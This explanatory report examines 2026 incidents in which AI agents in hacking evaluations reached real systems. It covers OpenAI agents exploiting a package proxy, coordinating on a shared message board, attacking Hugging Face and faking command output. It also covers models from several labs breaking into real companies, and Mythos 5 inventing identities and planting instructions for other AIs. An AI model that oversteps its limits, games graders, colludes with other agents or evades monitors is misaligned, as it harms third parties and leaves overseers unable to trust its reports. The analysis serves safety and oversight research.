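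OpenAI says that its test infrastructure remained secure as designed, and that it "does not rely on" container-host isolation or the virtual machine's boundary for security. By that account, neither barrier was a containment boundary. OpenAI doesn't say there what the containment boundary was, so an outsider can't tell how far the model was from breaking it. If the whole virtual machine counts as the sandbox, the model never left, and the comparison with Mythos Preview raises the same disagreement about where a sandbox ends.

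OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking and called the behaviour "benign", within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also said the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals can seek the same things as a means to those goals, such as more resources or access. When o1-preview's task proved impossible, it gained control of the test host and used that control to finish the task.

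ZME Science retold the story more dramatically, calling what the model did next "unprecedented" and writing that o1 had "hacked its own challenge". OpenAI (2024) reported in December that it had not seen this kind of reward hacking in its cybersecurity tests of the full o1 model. The newer model may have behaved better, or it may have had a working challenge and no exposed controls to find.

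## What happened when a boundary that was meant to hold was broken?

By OpenAI's account, its test infrastructure stayed secure in the o1-preview episode of 2024. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. While working on ExploitGym, the benchmark built from real software flaws, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process user-uploaded datasets. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

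About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### What OpenAI planted and what it relied on

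The ExploitGym agents were meant to attack only their target programs. According to METR, they were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI relied on the other barriers around the agents to contain them.

| Boundary | State before the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The target program | Planted to be crossed, through one assigned flaw | Agents attacked it as asked, but some flaws turned out to be unusable |
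| The separation between agents | Open by mistake | Agents left each other messages in the package proxy |
| The container around each agent | Meant to hold | Some agents took over the virtual machine outside it |
| The package proxy | Meant to hold | Agents made it contact the internet for them |
| The outbound network controls | Meant to hold | They blocked a direct attempt, and the agent went round them through the proxy |
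| Hugging Face's own defences | Meant to hold, and no part of the test | Agents broke in |

The package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, ran OpenAI's internal copy of the package registries. It had an internet connection for downloading packages, but the agents did not. Many agents also shared one copy of it. The agents' isolation from the internet and from each other therefore depended on the same software.

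The agents could communicate by creating files or folders in the proxy with the access they already had, and as METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. OpenAI believed the agents were separated from each other, but its setup didn't separate them, so this part of the incident was a misconfiguration. The escape happened when agents exploited flaws in the proxy to reach the internet.

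On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it. The agent then sent its requests through the proxy, which those controls didn't block because its connection had to stay open for downloads.

### How a missing file led to a message board

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files even though the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to make the proxy fetch the files, but it left a file of its own in the proxy. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the proxy asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and began adding to them.

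By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the proxy. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the disallowed internet access.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to this chronology, OpenAI began training the new, "highly persistent" research model that later drove the attack on 11 June. The model trained with access to the same proxy and the notes in it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of them, so the leak in the training environment probably helped to produce the model's tendency to look for others.

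On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the proxy.

### The alert of 27 June

The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep in OpenAI's research network. A port sweep is a systematic check of which services on other machines will answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was also using the proxy as a message board and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

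OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The most likely reason is that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that would be alarming on an office network, such as port sweeps, exploits and stolen passwords. Once responders have traced an alert to such a test, they may think they have explained it.

After establishing where the traffic came from, responders still have to ask whether the test allowed the agent to touch the machines at the other end. An ExploitGym agent was authorised to attack its own target, but no task included a sweep of OpenAI's research network. The responders had identified the proxy's role, so they evidently knew a good deal about where the traffic was going. The expected attack traffic therefore didn't literally hide the breach from them, but it seems to have made the breach look like part of the exercise.

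A large volume of expected traffic can also hide a breach. METR examined the part of the proxy's storage that became the main message board in July, which held about 20 million entries. Excluding the messages, METR estimated that fewer than 5% of the entries looked like ordinary package use, while more than 90% seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks. An alarm for abnormal activity would work poorly where most activity is abnormal.

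OpenAI had another chance a week later, when the agents' heavy use crashed the proxy on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account and software that let agents run commands there. They took the proxy offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and brought up a rebuilt copy on 6 July. Hacking evaluations resumed the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had noticed it in late May and the responders of 27 June had noticed it again. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

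Nobody at Hugging Face was expecting attacks as part of a test. When the company's automated monitoring connected several suspicious signals, it treated them as an intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

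On 19 July, OpenAI again traced an alert about suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but this time it began shutting the runs down, about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and took control of a machine underneath the proxy. OpenAI's timeline also lists an agent solving its intended challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, so the evaluation produced a valid-looking result during a serious breach.

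OpenAI now says that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

### From the restart to disclosure

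Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That evening, one of them started the main message board with a request for help. METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

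On 10 July, an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used malicious datasets to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information and then run commands. Within 13 hours, they had expanded their access from one worker to administrator level across several groups of machines.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an external process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

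Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the attacker had used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while cleaning up after its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after finding that its attacker had taken them, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, eight weeks after agents had first used the proxy to reach the internet.

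### Tasks that nobody could solve

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. Its assigned flaw was in a part of the target whose output the program threw away, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. The agent spent hours working this out and then asked on the board for ideas.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

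A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. METR cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that roughly 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had not solved. Both figures could be right. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so a model could get credit on an impossible task by using some other flaw.

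The broken tasks partly explain why agents looked for a way around the test. The pattern was the same in May, when the missing pieces were ordinary files. An agent that fails an impossible task has done nothing wrong. Testers can't guarantee that every task in a large benchmark is solvable, so the containment has to hold even when agents are stuck.

### Agents that recognised the limits

The agents' written reasoning contains strong evidence that many knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

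Some agents refused to take part. Others objected only to particular steps. For example, when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation.

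Searching the full set of transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

METR looked for signs that the agents understood the limits in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it can't say what share of the 700 attackers did. There was so much material that METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and worried that its summaries made the agents' behavior look better than it was.

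### How the explanation changed between July and August

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions". It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention the message board or the events of May and June. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

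Several points changed as those details came out. The first statement called the model "pre-release", but it was later described as a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The statement also said the agents moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access, whereas the August technical report says they got out through the proxy itself. On 19 July, OpenAI's team had discovered an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the exchange with Hugging Face was needed to connect it to the break-in there.

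The biggest revision is to the agents' motive. They had little need to steal answers, because most had already derived the correct flag from ExploitGym's public code. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the joint report that the agents developed this universal cheat within four hours.

The agents kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to reject any flag obtained without using the assigned flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once and received full marks.

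METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed about 60% as mainly interested in the grader and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want old transcripts to see how the grader had judged them. OpenAI's August accounts include the belief about the grader but name the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR's version better fits the fact that the agents already had their flags.

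The difference affects what would have prevented the attack. Hiding the answers better would have done little to deter agents that already had them. Telling agents accurately how OpenAI would grade them might have removed much of their reason to continue, though it would also have rewarded the cheating.

The August reports also seem to disagree about whether agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent made one command appear to run while another actually ran, or faked a command's output. The examples METR examined were small, obvious tests. Perhaps OpenAI means a different set of logs, but METR believed its transcripts were the real record. METR discovered the successful fakes only on its third visit to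 OpenAI, after receiving a much fuller set of transcripts.

### Why this counts as a real failure

OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the controls were meant to isolate the agents. A company could say the same after a planned test that went embarrassingly far, so these statements are fairly weak evidence on their own that the failure was real. Events that OpenAI didn't control are more persuasive. Hugging Face published its account and went to law enforcement before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI, and nobody had asked Hugging Face to consent to a test. OpenAI also enquired as a worried customer, which would make little sense if it had planned the attack.

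The flaws also suggest a real containment failure. The agents got out through weaknesses in Artifactory that its developer, JFrog, didn't know about, and OpenAI reported them so that JFrog could fix them. Testers who plant a weakness normally choose one they already understand, as AISI did for SandboxEscapeBench. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, rebuilt the affected systems and locked away the research model, which would be unusual after a test that had gone as planned.

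The week from 27 June to 4 July is harder to classify. By then, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misusing the proxy, but the run continued. Nobody had left the hole as a challenge, so the agents' use of it wasn't part of a planned test. But OpenAI was still relying on a barrier that its responders had reason to distrust.

The July escape is a clearer case because OpenAI had repaired the proxy by then. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt copy failed. Agents got through about a day and a half later, using a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

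## What if the path out was open, by mistake or on purpose?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get from their test environment to the internet. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It found that Claude had also broken into real organisations, but through a connection that nobody had closed. The test environments came from Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. AI developers hire Irregular to test models before release, and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also attacked real companies from its environments.

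### Anthropic's four incidents

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them contained attacks on real systems, and four of those hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September, it added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

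Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage, according to the July report. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, Claude failed to get the name from the simulated target, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had stolen credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its September account of the most aggressive run, Anthropic added that Claude had downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

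Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to try to get the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked login details, which Claude used to get into the firm's live database.

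The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, scanned about 9,000 possible targets on the internet and broke into one company's systems.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's testing software kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

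So three of the four models turned to the internet after losing their target or failing to get the flag from it, much as OpenAI's agents had done when their tasks proved impossible. None of them had to bypass anything like OpenAI's package proxy to get online. But "misconfiguration" describes only how Claude reached the internet. The organisations it attacked had passwords and access controls meant to keep intruders out, and Claude got past them.

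### Who thought the internet was off?

Anthropic blames the open connection on both a misconfiguration that neither company knew about and a "misunderstanding" between them. These explanations don't quite fit together, because if there was a misunderstanding, one of the companies may have known that the internet was available.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access "was unintentionally made available". It adds that controlled access is sometimes critical for realism, because real attackers use the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes the evaluations as "typically internet-enabled", whereas OpenAI (2026) says that its tests at Irregular were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Sabin also cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI developers weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

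Irregular may have meant to block the internet and failed. Or it may normally have run its tests with some internet access, while the developers who ordered them believed there was none and wrote their prompts accordingly. In that case, Irregular left the path open on purpose without the developers realizing it. Irregular's first lesson from the affair gives this second explanation some support. The company plans a clearer process for agreeing on each challenge's set-up with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings".

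"Open by mistake" is still the best description, since Irregular and the developers all say that nobody intended these models to have the access they had. The written test plan that Irregular and each developer agreed on would show what each side expected. The change history of each scenario's network settings would show whether someone switched access on or failed to switch it off.

### A fictional company with a real web address

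Irregular says it normally checks its fictional company names against real companies and websites. In a scenario testing whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database, the check missed a little-known web domain that matched the fictional name. The vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models attacked the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. One model moved on to another site with a somewhat similar name, where it found publicly posted login details.

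On a sealed network, the clash would have done no harm. With internet access, a stuck agent searching for more of its target's systems could find a real company that seemed to match. The developers' prompts made the confusion more likely, because an agent that believes it has no internet access has some reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the simulation.

OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. It too had told its models they had no internet access. One of them mistook a real website for the fictional target, exploited a basic weakness in it, found login details, and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI it had found no effects beyond the site's own data. OpenAI doesn't name the model or give the number of runs.

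Meta has disclosed less. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed the company's internal systems. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give further details of what the model did.

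Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote in a letter that a misconfiguration had left the internet unblocked for Muse Spark. The office also wrote in the same letter that the model "gained unauthorized internet access", which sounds as though it had broken through something.

Several of these announcements may concern the same victim. Irregular says that different models targeted the real domain. Inside the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, Claude found user accounts with names like "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. A small company could have been broken into repeatedly by agents from competing developers. Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI don't name the company, so an outsider can't count the victims across their reports.

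Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly secured that most leading models could break in. That is a reasonable argument about capabilities but a much weaker one about behaviour, since a model can decline to attack a site however weak its passwords are. Anthropic's first assessment was similar, but a longer study led it to conclude in September that its models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence around them.

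### What had the testers told the models about their target?

Anthropic's prompts had set no limits on where to look for the flag. In September, the company added that none of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that in the scenario with the name clash, the instructions included both the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. By Irregular's account, models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions".

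Both statements can be true, because instructions can give an agent its target's address without forbidding it to go elsewhere. A human tester would probably treat the listed addresses as the limits of the job, but Irregular doesn't claim that its instructions prohibited anything. The two companies may also be describing different parts of the same text, since Anthropic refers to its own evaluation prompt and Irregular to the instructions for its scenario.

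Anthropic's September analysis supports Irregular's account of the addresses. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target before it found the real company, so it evidently had the target's address. The July report gave a different impression by saying that Claude "ran into difficulty reaching its simulated target".

How much the model is to blame depends partly on whether it was given the target's internal addresses. An agent that knows only a company's name could easily mistake a website with that name for its target. If it also has the target's internal addresses, it has a reason to doubt that a public website belongs to the exercise. The developers would still be partly to blame for telling it that the internet was out of reach.

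The complete instructions from the four Opus 4.7 runs, including any text Irregular supplied, would settle this. The transcript Anthropic has published is from the Mythos 5 run, which used a different scenario. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, so METR should be able to read the instructions in full. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agreement also covers Irregular's records.

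In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude found a document in the simulation saying that one of the fictional company's users would regularly install a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing such a package was the intended solution, but considers it plausible. If it was, Irregular had planted a weakness that an agent could exploit only through a package registry, and the simulation needed its own registry to contain the attack. If it wasn't, Claude found an unplanned route and followed it onto the real internet. Irregular's design notes for the challenge should show which is true.

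### One issue or several?

Irregular says all the later disclosures refer to "the same underlying issue" that Anthropic reported on 30 July, and that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario and that the fourth took place in another challenge.

The routes to the internet also varied. Opus 4.7's container had direct access. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online, and the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it came across during the exercise. A general failure to control internet access could explain all of these routes, but one faulty scenario could not.

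Irregular is most likely counting only the name clash. In its post, it focuses on that scenario and notes that several customers' models were involved. OpenAI describes the same kind of clash, and the reports on Google mention one too. For Meta, the only source is Irregular, which says it was the "exact same" problem. Irregular may well be right that the other developers' announcements all stem from one scenario, but its count then leaves out three of Anthropic's four incidents.

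Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes from Irregular's statement that the story is about managing suppliers, because it involves one misconfigured environment. Constantin writes that it would be about what models can do if four developers had lost control of four models. This is a fair correction to coverage that had treated each announcement as a new breakout, but the models still behaved differently. Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 recognised one and kept going.

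Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about one in 23,500, which is consistent with that. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 141,006 runs took place in Irregular's environments, and its search missed some runs with internet access. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent with an open connection will attack a real system.

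Irregular could settle the count by publishing a list of the affected runs, giving the developer, model, scenario, date and route to the internet for each, and a code name for each victim. Readers could then choose whether to count causes, runs or victims. Each developer knows only about its own models, so Irregular is probably the only company that could compile this list.

### Google's "mistaken identity"

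Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a capture-the-flag test at Irregular. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. According to Sabin, Gemini guessed passwords for one system until it got in. In the other two cases, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems.

Google's account comes mainly from Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes her as saying that the model guessed credentials for websites it thought were part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases. Irregular says the model wasn't supposed to be able to get online and that the same security issues caused the incidents at the other developers.

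By these accounts, Google's case belongs with the others from Irregular. The internet connection was open by mistake, and what Gemini did through it was outside the scope of the test. Some of the coverage suggests an escape. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, wrote that Gemini "was able to leave its sandbox", and the Wall Street Journal called the incident the "First Known Breakout by Google's AI" in a headline that Willison (2026) reproduces. Gemini did defeat barriers belonging to the three companies, but neither Google nor Irregular mentions any that it had to defeat to leave the sandbox.

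Google reportedly didn't disclose the incident earlier because it didn't consider it misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google called the case "mistaken identity", and Adkins said the model had "acted appropriately". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly took no information. If so, it did less harm than Opus 4.7. But it stopped only after entering systems it had no permission to use.

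Whether Gemini was misaligned is also a separate question from whether the containment failed. A well-meaning model could have made the same mistake and still broken into three companies. Google's explanation covers the model's motives but gives no reason for keeping quiet about the open connection.

Irregular's account of the scenario describes one real domain and one site with a similar name, but Google reported three companies. The login details from the public repository may have belonged to firms with other names, or more than one scenario may have been involved.

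### AISI's deliberately open connection

AISI itself had enabled internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. OpenAI describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a final flag.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

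AISI's review found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is large, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Sol's run was affected too, because it used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within scope if the earlier ones had left nothing behind.

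In the most serious sequence of actions, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of the open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages, some with malicious files attached, and planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

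### Does AISI's "not an escape" hold up?

AISI states that no model escaped the sandbox, and the evidence supports this if "sandbox" means the virtual machines AISI used to keep the agents away from its other systems. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of these machines or attack its infrastructure.

AISI defines the sandbox as the barrier between the test and its own internal systems. AISI had removed the barrier on the public-facing side, so the agents had nothing to escape from there. The statement is true, but it shouldn't reassure the people the agents contacted. It is also easy to misread, because a cyber range can sound like the place that confined the agents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, for example, describes the two ranges as "sandboxed environments". The ranges were the agents' targets, and according to OpenAI, Sol acted as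 it did while looking for a way into one.

AISI classified one of Sol's two actions as out of scope, but it is the closer of the two to an escape. Sol used a public tunnelling service, which forwards internet traffic to a private machine, to try to make a server inside its test environment reachable from outside. The server held attack code meant for software on the range. Sol did this over a connection that AISI had opened so that agents could fetch things. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. If AISI had been relying on a block against incoming connections, getting round it would have been an escape. Neither AISI nor OpenAI mentions such a block, so AISI's classification seems right.

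Mythos 5 also used Tor to bypass some of GitHub's network restrictions, which set off AISI's alert. Like the passwords in the Irregular cases, these restrictions were meant to work but weren't part of AISI's containment.

AISI hadn't forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders, but according to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks in scope and listed several systems as out of scope. So the agents had a written list of what they could attack, and an open-source project on GitHub wasn't on it. They had no guidance on what they could do elsewhere to support the attack, such as opening accounts or writing to strangers.

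Some of the prompts also contained an error that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. An agent in that position has to choose between failing the task and breaking its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because in some runs agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

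AISI left the connection open on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer-grained network restrictions in its other evaluations. Unlike the developers in the Irregular cases, who were wrong about the network, AISI knew how its network worked but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

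### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In Frontier Security's test, Kimi K3 got a benchmark's answers from a public repository on GitHub, a site that the network filter's allowlist let it reach. It therefore didn't defeat the filter or break into anyone's system. Containment held, but the test result was undermined, because a model that has read the answers hasn't shown that it can solve the problems. The path was open by mistake if Frontier Security didn't know that its rules allowed GitHub. If it did know, the path was open on purpose, and the mistake was leaving the answers where the model could reach them.

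In both Kimi's case and AISI's, the agent had permission to fetch software and a connection to GitHub. People can publish on GitHub as well as download from it, and a filter that checks only the address can't allow one and block the other. Kimi used the site to read a file, which looks trivial next to Mythos 5's use of it to submit malicious code and write to other agents.

The table sorts the boundaries in these cases by their state before the test.

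| Boundary | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in Irregular's tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Open by mistake | Agents got online and attacked real organisations |
| Those organisations' own defences | Meant to hold, and no part of the test | Agents got in |
| Internet access in AISI's test | Deliberately open | Some agents used it against real people and organisations |
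| AISI's virtual machines | Meant to hold | They held |
| AISI's list of networks to attack | Meant to hold, but only as a written rule | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it |
| What AISI's agents could do online to support their attack | Never specified | Agents opened accounts, and Mythos 5 invented identities and wrote to strangers |
| Kimi K3's access to GitHub | Deliberately open, or open by mistake if the testers overlooked it | Kimi read the answer key |

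## Can the model's behaviour show which boundaries were real?

Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins during its tests at Irregular relied on the reasoning Claude wrote out between actions, in which it often called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this to mean that Claude had mistaken real companies for parts of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that reading on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

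If a model's account of its situation were reliable, outsiders might be able to tell from a transcript alone what kind of event had happened. The September assessment is a hard test of that idea because Anthropic compared what its models said with what they did when researchers changed the evidence the models saw.

### How Anthropic studied the transcripts

The researchers first read Claude's reasoning and matched each stretch with the action that followed it. This gave them Claude's stated reasons for what it did, but written reasoning doesn't include everything that influences a model.

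They also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a follow-up question from a human and had the model answer, as if someone had interrupted the run. The wording affected the answers. For example, the model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

The researchers used resampling to find out what caused an action. They picked a point in the transcript, edited the evidence just before it and reran the model from there many times. Another AI model graded whether the original model still took the harmful step in each run. If it did so more or less often, the edited evidence probably mattered. In longer reruns, a Claude model simulated the result of each command, so nothing reached the internet. One weakness of this method is that the rerun model inherits a history of misconduct, which may encourage it to continue.

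The last method was interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. One tool translates that activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, but the translation sometimes contains made-up details. Another measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word, so it can only score single words.

Anthropic trusts the reading and the questions most because researchers have the most practice interpreting them, though both depend on the model reporting honestly. AI graders did most of the classifying, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

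### Three models with an open connection

Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI, could recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command result from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had explicitly labelled only three results (1%) as real.

The model's answers also depended on when the researchers asked. Around the time it committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, almost none did. Later in the run, the software replaced the model's long history with a summary, and the share rose to about 40%, although a summary adds no new evidence. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer would stay private, compared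 with 13% without that assurance.

The resampling results are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

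Interpretability adds a little evidence. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation tool translated some of the model's internal activity as recognising something real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive.

The internal research model put more effort into the question, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It had classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy shown the same evidence piece by piece classified 66% that way.

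This model had stopped once it recognised a real company, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign. But when the researchers reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they made the company's name fictitious and rose to 100% when they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the target was real. The model's behaviour therefore depended on what it thought was real, but the original stop was largely luck. In another experiment, the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

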